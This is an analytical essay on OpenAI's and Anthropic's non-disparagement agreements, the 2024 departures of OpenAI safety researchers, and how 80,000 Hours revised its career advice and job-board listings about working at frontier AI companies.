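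Piper's account is more convincing than the suspicion that OpenAI had quietly left out its most prominent critics, since leaving them out would have been hard to hide and of little use to the company. But the release had gaps. In some messages, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" certain provisions, although the original contract required both parties to sign any change. OpenAI also did not promise to let critics take part in tender offers. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not address what they had signed or might say.

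Piper said that the exception for mutual clauses covered Sutskever and probably also Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever's warm farewell to OpenAI's leadership therefore carries even less weight than his role in the board crisis would suggest. If she was right about Anthropic's leaders, a candidate could not take their restraint about OpenAI as a sign that they had little against it.

### The open letter and the complaint to the SEC

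On 4 June 2024 a group of OpenAI employees, with Kokotajlo among the organisers, published *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite their confidentiality agreements.

Few specific charges came with the letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only concrete allegation in the accompanying press coverage was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories said that agreements they had accepted as a condition of their jobs kept them from saying more.

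Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement, so its non-disparagement clause cannot explain why he alleged so little. Outsiders could not tell whether his ordinary duty of confidentiality, which continues after an employee leaves, held him back or whether he had few specific incidents to report.

Other OpenAI whistleblowers, who stayed anonymous, filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyers then wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and the Washington Post made the letter public that month. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations: OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC, employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, OpenAI kept unlawful agreements secret, and it made employees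 give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers wanted fines even where a company had already corrected its contracts.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation. He set a deadline of 15 August.

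It is unclear whether the SEC acted on the complaint, but it still enforces the rule the complaint was based on. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker under that rule for separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing. Even a successful complaint would have done little for job candidates, because the rule protects people only when they talk to the SEC, not to prospective colleagues.

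### What silence could tell a candidate

When former employees are free to speak, their silence is good evidence about an employer. The exit agreements removed most of the value of that evidence, and invented figures can show how much. Suppose a candidate thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's safety staff trust the company or distrust it. Of those who leave, 10% will criticise it openly if the staff trust it, and 60% if they distrust it. She looks up five former safety researchers and finds no criticism from any of them.

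If all five decided freely and independently whether to speak out, the chance of finding no criticism is 0.9⁵, or 59%, at a trusted company and 0.4⁵, or 1%, at a distrusted one. Her confidence that staff trust OpenAI should then rise from 50% to 98%. If an exit agreement silences nine out of ten would-be critics, only 1% of leavers speak out at a trusted company and 6% at a distrusted one. The chances of finding no criticism are then 95% and 73%, and her confidence should rise only to 56%.

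The secrecy clause did more harm to job candidates than the non-disparagement clause. A candidate who knows about the non-disparagement clause can allow for it and reach an estimate of 56%, while one who doesn't will reach 98% on the same evidence. Until May 2024, nearly every candidate was unaware of it. Most OpenAI employees didn't know either, because they would see the full agreement only when they left.

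Candidates had to make a similar correction for good reports about OpenAI. Nobody had to praise the company, so a warm account from a former researcher was still some evidence in its favor. But a candidate could no longer rely on the balance of good reports to bad. If five happy and five unhappy people leave, and the unhappy ones say nothing, she hears five recommendations and no complaints.

The words "to any third party" covered even frank private conversations, but some people talked anyway. Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies honestly beyond a small number of trusted people. The agreements therefore kept less from candidates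 who already had friends in the field than from those applying from outside it.

Barnes also gave the best reason to think the exit agreement was only part of what kept people quiet. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. Three other pressures seemed stronger to her. Confidentiality agreements covered anything a person had seen inside the company. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by becoming less willing to do joint research or by making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to remain neutral experts rather than become campaigners.

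She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before, but the people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team's compute in May 2024 feared for theirs, which was partly why they stayed anonymous. All three pressures she described outlasted the release. In October 2026, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

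Equity affects what former employees say even when no contract restricts them, because they profit when the company does well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, stressed that he had left two months before his equity vested. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Candidates can ask a former employee whether they still hold shares. They can also ask what the person signed, although before May 2024 an honest answer would have breached the contract.

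### Anthropic's severance terms

In July 2024 it became clear that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses. Oliver Habryka, who had criticised Anthropic's strategy the year before, wrote that he was confident of this from private information. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

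Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such a clause to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which typically offer extra pay to people a company dismisses or lays off, and in some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

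McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. This understated the restriction on at least one former employee, who had left in mid-2022 and responded that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to talk about them. The company released this former employee from his entire agreement. He did not think Anthropic had behaved especially badly, and another person, who had left in June 2023, said the company had never offered him such an agreement.

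| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who faced the clause | Departing staff in general, with some exceptions | People offered severance agreements, and staff on some contracts outside the US |
| What a refusal put at risk | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | The severance payment, but no vested equity |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal the agreement | At least one agreement had an explicit ban on revealing it |
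| Time to decide | Seven days in at least two cases | Not public |
| Change in 2024 | Release from 23 May, except for mutual clauses | Removal of the terms from 1 June; in July, freedom to disclose and a promise not to enforce against safety concerns |

Employees who refused OpenAI's exit agreement risked losing vested equity they had earned over years, which could be worth millions of dollars, whereas those who refused Anthropic's severance agreement gave up money the company did not yet owe them, often a few weeks' or months' pay in agreements of this kind. Clauses like Anthropic's are common, so Benton-Hayes's description of OpenAI's threat as unusual would not apply to them. One startup founder found non-disparagement and confidentiality terms in both of the template severance letters that an investor and a law firm had given him.

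Anthropic's clauses probably silenced far fewer people, since most people who resign from a company are never offered severance. But severance offers often go to people the company has dismissed, who are among the most likely to have a complaint. The secrecy made it hard for job candidates to learn about Anthropic from this group, as it had at OpenAI, though on a smaller scale.

Anthropic began changing its contracts ten days after Piper's second article but did not say so publicly until Habryka raised the matter. A candidate who chose Anthropic over OpenAI that June because of OpenAI's exit agreements was right that they were much worse than Anthropic's, but did not know Anthropic had any.

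## Who left OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 and how many joined Anthropic

By late August 2024, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI at OpenAI had left, by the estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. At least five of the people who left OpenAI's safety staff that year joined Anthropic. The true number is probably higher, because it is hard to confirm where some of the others went next.

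### Kokotajlo's estimate

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's count that about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He had quit in April and was no longer at the company when most of the others left. His main source was probably friends still doing safety work at OpenAI, but he did not publish the 30 names. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record, and the statement she quotes does not give a different figure.

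Kahn's reporting on the Superalignment team allows a rough check of Kokotajlo's figure of 16. About 25 people remained on the team in mid-May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Goldman names eight people who left later, including the cofounder John Schulman, who had not been on the team. If the other seven all had been, about 18 members would have remained in August, which is close to Kokotajlo's figure. The two numbers need not match exactly, since he was also counting people from outside the team.

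Kokotajlo counted only people concerned with future, much more capable systems. He left out the larger staff who worked on the safety of existing products, such as by stopping ChatGPT from writing malware. He also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work, so the 16 were not all sidelined. In October, Fortune wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August, a broader claim than Kokotajlo's.

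His figures also cover only one group of people and do not measure how the size of OpenAI's safety effort changed. The company grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, and some of the recruits may have worked on long-term safety. But recruits could not quickly replace the people who had designed the research programme, and a growing company does not usually lose almost half of a specialist group within eight months.

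Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. He described them as "people sort of individually giving up", but told Goldman he could not speak for everyone's reasons.

### Where they went

The table covers 15 people who left in 2024. Thirteen left before Kokotajlo's estimate, and Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng left after it. "By August" means that Goldman reported that the person left after the May resignations but didn't give a month.

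| Name | Left | Role at OpenAI | Stated reason | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Manager of a four-person interpretability team | Lost trust in OpenAI | METR (nonprofit) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April | Superalignment researcher | OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking | His own investment firm |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | AI Futures Project (nonprofit) |
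| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | A personally meaningful project | Safe Superintelligence, which he cofounded |
| Jan Leike | May | Head of alignment, co-head of Superalignment | Disagreed with leaders over priorities | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | July | Alignment researcher | None known at the time | Not confirmed |
| Collin Burns | By August | Superalignment researcher | None known | Anthropic |
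| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | By August | Superalignment researcher | None known | Anthropic |
| Jonathan Uesato | By August | Safety researcher | None known | Not confirmed |
| Steven Bills | By August | Safety researcher | None known | Not confirmed |
| Yuri Burda | By August | Safety researcher | None known | Not confirmed |
| Todor Markov | By August | Researcher | Distrust of Altman, stated in 2025 | Anthropic |
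| John Schulman | August | Cofounder, head of alignment research after Leike | Closer focus on alignment and hands-on work | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | November | Vice president for research and safety | Wanted to try something new | Thinking Machines Lab, which she cofounded |

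Of the five who moved to Anthropic, Leike and Schulman announced their moves. *Jan Kirchner*, a profile on the website of the research nonprofit Foresight Institute, describes Kirchner as an alignment researcher at Anthropic. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) lists Burns as a member of Anthropic's staff. Markov was working there by April 2025, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). These sources do not show when Kirchner, Burns and Markov started at Anthropic or whether they did anything else first.

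Of the 15 people in the table, five, or a third, are known to have joined Anthropic. They make up 45% of the 11 whose destinations are known. If the other four, Wu, Uesato, Bills and Burda, also went to Anthropic, the share would be nine of 15, or 60%. The lowest figure, a third, may be too low. When 12 former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI answered that "some of these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, and Goldman identified only Markov as working there. Wu was among the 12, but so were eight people who are not in the table, so OpenAI may not have meant him.

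The table is incomplete and over-represents people whom Kokotajlo or journalists thought worth naming. Safety researchers Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe had also left by mid-May, as had Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law and went to the nonprofit Institute for Law & AI. Because the table lists so few people, adding three or four more could change the share by several percentage points.

Anthropic was the most common known destination, but it did not account for most of the known moves. Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Weng started companies. Saunders and Kokotajlo went to nonprofits, and Brundage chose to work independently. Saunders has since left METR, according to METR's *William Saunders*.

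All five confirmed moves to Anthropic were among the ten people who left between May and August. None of the three who left before May went there, and neither did the two who left after August. Leike's arrival at Anthropic may have drawn others after him, but it is equally plausible that the news about compute and exit agreements, which came out in the same weeks, pushed people out just as Anthropic was hiring. Ten people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

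### Who said they distrusted OpenAI

In August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a joint letter about a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said they had joined OpenAI to help make powerful AI safe, and resigned because "we lost trust" that it would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly (Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*). Saunders had resigned on 15 February, according to his LessWrong profile (William_S), and at first declined to say why.

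Neither man went to Anthropic, which is consistent with some people leaving because of OpenAI itself rather than for a better offer from a competitor. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he began considering leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". The revelations of May 2024 came too late to explain either resignation.

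Leike and Markov are the only two of the five known recruits to Anthropic who publicly criticised OpenAI. Leike criticised its priorities when he resigned. Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements in the April 2025 declaration. He also said he had come to see OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, as a "smoke screen" that had served to attract and keep idealistic staff, though he did not quite say that this was why he had left. He told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that he was only helping his new employer.

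The Decoder reported that, according to the former employees' filing, some of them had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed OpenAI's nonprofit would keep the company honest. Anthropic had been a serious option for these people from the start, so losing faith in OpenAI could be enough to make them move there, even if Anthropic had become no more attractive.

Wu gave no known reason when he left, but he signed on to the brief, which accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission. The views of Burns, Kirchner, Uesato, Bills and Burda are harder to determine. They left after OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, so their silence is slightly stronger evidence that they had no grievance than the silence of people who left in 2023. But they still owed OpenAI confidentiality, and some probably still held its equity, so their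 silence doesn't establish that they were content.

Brundage fits neither group well. He told colleagues that OpenAI was an "incredibly high impact opportunity" and that it needed employees who cared about its mission. He also wrote that its limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable for a company. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had complained to Goldman of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage's milder account gives that complaint some support. Someone who leaves for this reason has less reason to join another AI company, which will also have secrets and a public image to protect.

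### Schulman's two moves

Schulman's departure is the best evidence that not every move to Anthropic was a protest. He had helped found OpenAI and took over its alignment research when the Superalignment team closed, then resigned less than three months later. In a note to colleagues, reproduced in the LessWrong post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he wrote that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, return to hands-on technical work, and do research "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He added that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

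Departing founders usually say kind things, as Sutskever did about the same leaders in May. Schulman's denial deserves somewhat more weight, because it was specific and he did not need to make it. But it contradicts Leike, who had held much the same responsibility until May. Both could be right if OpenAI gave alignment more support after Leike's public complaint. Schulman may also have judged the same level of support differently, since he had not been promised a fifth of the company's compute.

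Schulman's reference to the people he wanted to work with makes it harder to separate dissatisfaction with OpenAI from attraction to Anthropic. By August, many of the people at OpenAI who were "deeply engaged" with long-term alignment had left, and some of them were at Anthropic or on their way there. Schulman could have been satisfied with OpenAI's managers and still have found its alignment group less attractive than a year before. In that case, OpenAI would have lost him because of its earlier conduct, even though he had no complaint about that conduct himself.

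Anthropic confirmed on 5 February 2025 that John Schulman had left, about six months after he announced his move there. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he was sad to see Schulman go but fully supported his decision, as Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025) reported. Schulman wrote that leaving had not been easy, because he had enjoyed the research environment and his colleagues, but that he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He joined Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*), and became its chief scientist.

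Schulman chose to work for Murati again, which makes it harder to explain his departure from OpenAI as a reaction to its treatment of safety. Kahn's sources said she had taken part in decisions to refuse the Superalignment team compute. Fortune described her more neutrally, as the person who often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety-first researchers and its commercial staff. Schulman's moves from OpenAI to Anthropic to a new company within six months look more like those of a sought-after researcher choosing between interesting projects. He belongs in a count of people who moved to Anthropic, but his case does little to show that OpenAI's conduct drove them there.

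### Leike's team at Anthropic

Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) quotes his list of topics: scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided), weak-to-strong generalisation (drawing out a strong model's full abilities with training labels from a weaker supervisor) and automated alignment research. All three came from the programme he had run at OpenAI.

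Leike used the same announcement to look for recruits, as Data Phoenix noted. He was to report to Kaplan, and Anthropic's existing researchers on scalable oversight were to report to Leike as the team took shape. He later became co-head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Leike's move to Anthropic removed much of the usual difficulty of changing jobs for former members of the Superalignment team. Researchers who switch companies often have to abandon a line of work halfway through or persuade a new manager that it matters. Those who followed Leike could continue working on the same problem under a manager who already believed in it. He knew from daily work which of his old colleagues were good, which is difficult to learn from interviews. They could ask him how Anthropic treated its alignment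 researchers, and he was one of the few people who could compare the two companies from experience.

The case is strongest for Burns and Kirchner, who both coauthored OpenAI's December 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation with Leike and later did alignment research at Anthropic. Burns and Leike worked together again on a June 2025 paper in which Wen and colleagues tried to train a language model without any human labels. They had the model label a set of examples, searching for labels that it could easily predict from one another and that did not contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same sum could not both be labelled correct. They then trained the model on these labels.

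On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, the method worked as well as training on the correct answers. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The method failed when the researchers wanted something the model could not guess, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun.

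Training without human labels is close to the problem that the Superalignment team set out to solve. The paper also shows that at least one alignment project at Anthropic could use a leading commercial model, though not how much compute Leike's team received overall. Burns, however, had been studying how to draw out what models know without human labels since 2022, before OpenAI formed the team. He might have looked for a place to continue that work regardless of who ran it. By April 2026 he had left Anthropic too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cites a report that the US government had planned for him to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then changed its mind while he was joining.

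There is less evidence connecting the moves of the other two 2024 recruits, Schulman and Markov, to Leike. When Schulman left Anthropic, he thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario and others" for their support. "Jan" is most likely Leike, but Schulman's note on leaving OpenAI did not mention him. Nothing public connects Markov's move to Leike in particular. Even for Burns and Kirchner, the evidence shows shared work before and after the move but not who approached whom.

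The clearest documented case of an OpenAI safety researcher going to work under Leike came in January 2026, when Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, joined him at Anthropic. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* reported the move, citing The Verge. Vallone specialised in how models respond to users with mental health problems. That work was never part of the Superalignment programme, so a shared research agenda cannot have drawn her to Leike.

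## How career advice about OpenAI changed after May 2024

The people who left OpenAI had seen it from the inside, but career advisers, like most job candidates, had to judge it from news reports, public statements and conversations with people in the field. 80,000 Hours is the most useful adviser to examine because it wrote for alignment-minded candidates both before and after the events of May 2024.

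On 9 May 2024, five days before Sutskever resigned, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still grouped OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". The organisation decided that month to revise the guide, and later said that events of the past year had made it more concerned about jobs at such companies. By the end of August it had dropped the phrase, added specific warnings about OpenAI and stopped listing many of OpenAI's jobs.

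### Fewer OpenAI jobs on the job board

80,000 Hours changed its job board first. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton still defended listing non-safety jobs at the labs. By July, according to Conor Barnes, who ran the board, the only OpenAI jobs it listed were in information security and direct safety work. Barnes said the board had dropped jobs with a looser connection to safety because 80,000 Hours had less confidence in the company. The remaining listings were a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

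The cut left security jobs in place because their value depends little on trusting a company's managers. Security staff protect the model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and a theft would be dangerous whether or not the managers were honest. In the August 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours guessed that securing powerful systems did good at any company, regardless of how responsible it was, but that working in communications did not.

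Alignment research falls somewhere in between. It may reduce risk even at a careless company, but researchers depend on their managers for chips, access to models and permission to publish.

### The dispute over removing OpenAI

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, publicly asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. He cited the compute that the Superalignment team never received, the exit agreements, and Helen Toner's account of how Altman had dealt with OpenAI's board. He also said several former employees had told him, some of them privately, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

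Two waves of alignment researchers had already left OpenAI, and Arnold doubted that newcomers could change much from the inside. He accepted that some people might do good work there, but thought it took unusual skill. They would have to get on with OpenAI's managers without adopting their outlook, and distinguish research that reduces catastrophic risk from research that mostly improves the next product. A job board cannot select for these skills, because anyone can read it and apply. He therefore objected to the listings but was content for 80,000 Hours to keep publishing its longer guide, even though he disagreed with it and thought it was out of date.

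Arnold, who had many readers in the field, said he would reassess the company if Altman really left, but that an apology from Altman would count for little. A new version of the Superalignment team would not reassure him either, because he expected OpenAI to do the minimum needed to look good. A year earlier, in 2023, the announcement of such a team had been one of OpenAI's best recruiting tools.

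Barnes agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But he said the job board's purpose was to show people jobs in which they could help with important problems, and that some of those jobs were at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. He still expected the remaining OpenAI jobs to be good opportunities.

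Much of the argument that followed was about whether OpenAI described the jobs accurately. Arnold thought there was a 60% chance that one listing, for an alignment science researcher, was really for a job improving the models' capabilities, with some lip service to alignment. Barnes replied that he was happy for people to join the alignment science team and the Preparedness team, which looked for catastrophic risks in new models. He was less sure about the Safety Systems team, where safety work could blend into product work, and said the board should perhaps list fewer of that team's jobs.

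Barnes accepted that the teams might be short of resources, but he had the impression that they would keep working on their stated goals. He and Arnold could both have been right, because a company can employ people doing serious alignment research and also use the word "alignment" for a job that has little to do with it. Candidates have trouble telling from the advertisement which kind of job it is.

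Barnes judged the teams by what they published. He said he would stop recommending the alignment science team if its research did not match its description. This check is sensible but slow, and a candidate with an offer has only weeks to decide. It also depends on OpenAI letting its researchers publish, and Miles Brundage cited limits on publishing as a reason for leaving that October.

Barnes said he did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Arnold thought this was the wrong standard, because OpenAI's managers could describe a job ambiguously, deceive themselves about its value, or sincerely mean to do alignment research and be bad at it. He wanted 80,000 Hours to form its own opinion of each job.

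Arnold overreached once, when he cited OpenAI's relaxation of its ban on military uses as another example of an unreliable commitment. Oliver Habryka, who was at least as critical of the company, replied that OpenAI had never really promised not to work with militaries, and that calling this a broken promise made it harder to hold the company to the promises it had made. Arnold then edited his comment.

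Another participant questioned who benefited from the listings. OpenAI was the best-known AI company, so a researcher who learned of its jobs only from 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be someone who could do important safety work there. A researcher who already knew about the jobs but was hesitating might apply because 80,000 Hours had listed them, in which case the listing would be an endorsement in effect.

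This is a strong objection to listing alignment research jobs, but a weaker one to listing security jobs. Many experienced security engineers have heard of OpenAI but never considered that guarding model weights might matter to the world, and they can learn this from a listing.

### Whether a listing works as an endorsement

80,000 Hours tells users of its job board that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". It says that a listed job may be among the best opportunities for some of them, and that they should treat a listing as "a positive signal". It considers the absence of a listing neutral.

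The endorsement involves less checking than readers might expect. Staff normally look at the details of each job for less than a minute if they know the employer and type of job well. In that time they can read a team's description, but they can't find out whether the team gets the chips it asks for.

An adviser can endorse a job without endorsing the employer only when the two can be separated. In 2023 a post on the Superalignment team looked excellent on paper, but the problem turned out to be how the company treated the team. One participant in the dispute made much the same point, saying that a new recruit would be very surprised to learn that people in similar jobs had not been able to do them. Anyone who recommends an alignment job is therefore also judging the employer, even if they add a disclaimer.

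The evidence on how readers interpret the listings is anecdotal, and nobody in the dispute had a survey of the board's users. One user wrote that the disclaimers had always been there, but that many people, the writer included, had still regularly treated the board as a concrete path to impact. Another critic thought most readers would infer from a listing some approval of the employer. This critic said they would be surprised, and would think better of the policy, if a survey found that fewer than 10% of people browsing the board did so.

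The caveats can also get lost when other websites copy listings. In August 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which draws most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and a similar adviser called Probably Good, listed an OpenAI safety research job. The board described its listings as opportunities at "high-impact organisations" and labelled this one "Direct high impact on an important cause". A candidate who found the job there would have had no reason to suspect that 80,000 Hours had misgivings about OpenAI.

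The July dispute was also about how bluntly to word the warnings. Habryka argued that 80,000 Hours worked like a rating agency and had to be willing to publish bad ratings. He pointed to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and said many people were harmed because they took seriously what effective altruists said about it. Another participant agreed with the comparison but wanted a gentler tone, partly to avoid a feud and partly to avoid claiming more than the evidence supported.

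At the time the board's warning was very mild. The board wrote that OpenAI was "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work", a sentence that one critic called misleading and far too positive. Barnes said he had written it while "everything was happening" and then neglected to update it. After the dispute he changed the disclaimers so that readers would be less likely to infer an endorsement.

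So the board did endorse particular OpenAI jobs, and some of that approval very probably extended to the company. We don't know how much, or how many people took an OpenAI job because of a listing. But the board did reach people interested in AI jobs. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2026, reported that about 88% of users since the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole of society.

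### How the revised guide compared the companies

When the new guide came out in August, its overall verdict on working at a leading AI company was still "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours still thought such a job was the best option for some readers and still warned that many of these jobs could do harm. It based the verdict partly on three surveys of people it considered experts.

The organisation had made some details of the guide more cautious. In July a critic had complained that the guide did not list the risk of helping to build dangerous AI as the first drawback, and another participant had replied that it was second. The August version listed it first. The title also changed, from "leading" to "frontier" AI company. One participant in the July dispute had suggested the same change to the job board's wording, because "leading" seemed to confer status on the companies. The critics may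 not have caused either edit, since the revision had been under way since May.

The biggest change was that 80,000 Hours now discussed OpenAI separately. Under a heading about some companies being much more responsible than others, it listed two concerns. The first was the board crisis, in which Altman had seemed willing to move OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission would not bind them. 80,000 Hours thought this cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leaders or structure would reliably put safety first. The second was the departure of senior Superalignment staff and the reported failure to provide the promised compute, which it thought suggested "less investment in safety than many had previously thought". Elsewhere, it cited the exit agreements as an example of how a job at an AI company can restrict people after they leave.

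It listed no comparable concerns about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It also credited Anthropic for its responsible scaling policy, a 2023 commitment to match safety measures to each model's danger, which seemed to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt something similar.

80,000 Hours' updated advice called for extra scrutiny of OpenAI, but it never told candidates to choose Anthropic instead and left them to compare the two themselves. It distinguished most sharply between the companies that acknowledged catastrophic risk, including OpenAI, and Meta, which did not and whose chief AI scientist openly dismissed the subject. It also warned that all the companies faced the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, which it expected to make them behave more alike.

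The website AI Lab Watch scored AI companies on their public conduct, including how well they could assess their models' dangers and how they governed themselves. 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic scored highest overall, followed by OpenAI and then DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

OpenAI's second place is surprising because it had closed the Superalignment team three months earlier. It probably ranked that high partly because the scores measured what outsiders could see. A company can earn credit for publishing a safety framework, but outsiders won't know that a manager refused chips to a research team unless somebody leaks it. The ranking therefore left out much of what had damaged OpenAI's reputation. The scores also weren't fully independent of the guide, since 80,000 Hours thanked Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, for feedback on the text.

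### The ties to Anthropic

80,000 Hours had connections to Anthropic and disclosed some of them in a footnote. Its guide recommended an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do about risk. Karnofsky had cofounded Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The footnote was attached to the link to Karnofsky's article, although it mattered more in the comparison of the companies much further down. A reader who went straight to the warnings about OpenAI would not have learned that a cofounder of the adviser's main funder was married to the president of its competitor Anthropic. The complaint has since become much broader. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies.

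These ties are a poor explanation of why the advice changed in 2024, because they already existed in 2023, when 80,000 Hours declined to rank the three companies. The public evidence about OpenAI had changed since then. Every item on the list of concerns referred to an event that other sources had reported, and Arnold, who drew harsher conclusions from the same events, would have liked the job board to drop Anthropic too. The ties are more worrying as a possible reason for an omission. By August 2024 Anthropic had admitted that it had also used non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, but 80,000 Hours mentioned only OpenAI's. The omission is defensible because OpenAI's terms were much worse, but a candidate comparing the two companies would have wanted to know about Anthropic's as well.

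### Safety culture or a place where one more researcher counts

Even if a candidate accepts that the labs differ, the one with the best safety culture may not be the best one to join. The argument for joining it is that research goes better with managers' support, which that lab provides most. This assumes that most of a researcher's impact comes through the research itself. The argument for going elsewhere is that the lab already has many similar researchers, so a candidate would make more difference at a lab that has fewer of them and may build the first truly dangerous system. This assumes that a newcomer can get something done at a lab with a weaker safety culture.

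Mark Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, argued for the second line by comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind. He thought DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it had a lot of talent and owned its computers. Anthropic rented its chips, and a supplier such as Amazon might one day keep them for itself. DeepMind had also recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people there no longer had to move to join the company.

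Xu mainly suspected a bias in how people choose where to work. Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for safety researchers, so preferring it was a reasonable personal choice. But together, those choices could leave Anthropic with more safety researchers than would be best for the world, and DeepMind with too few. Xu had heard that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, but said he had no first-hand evidence of it.

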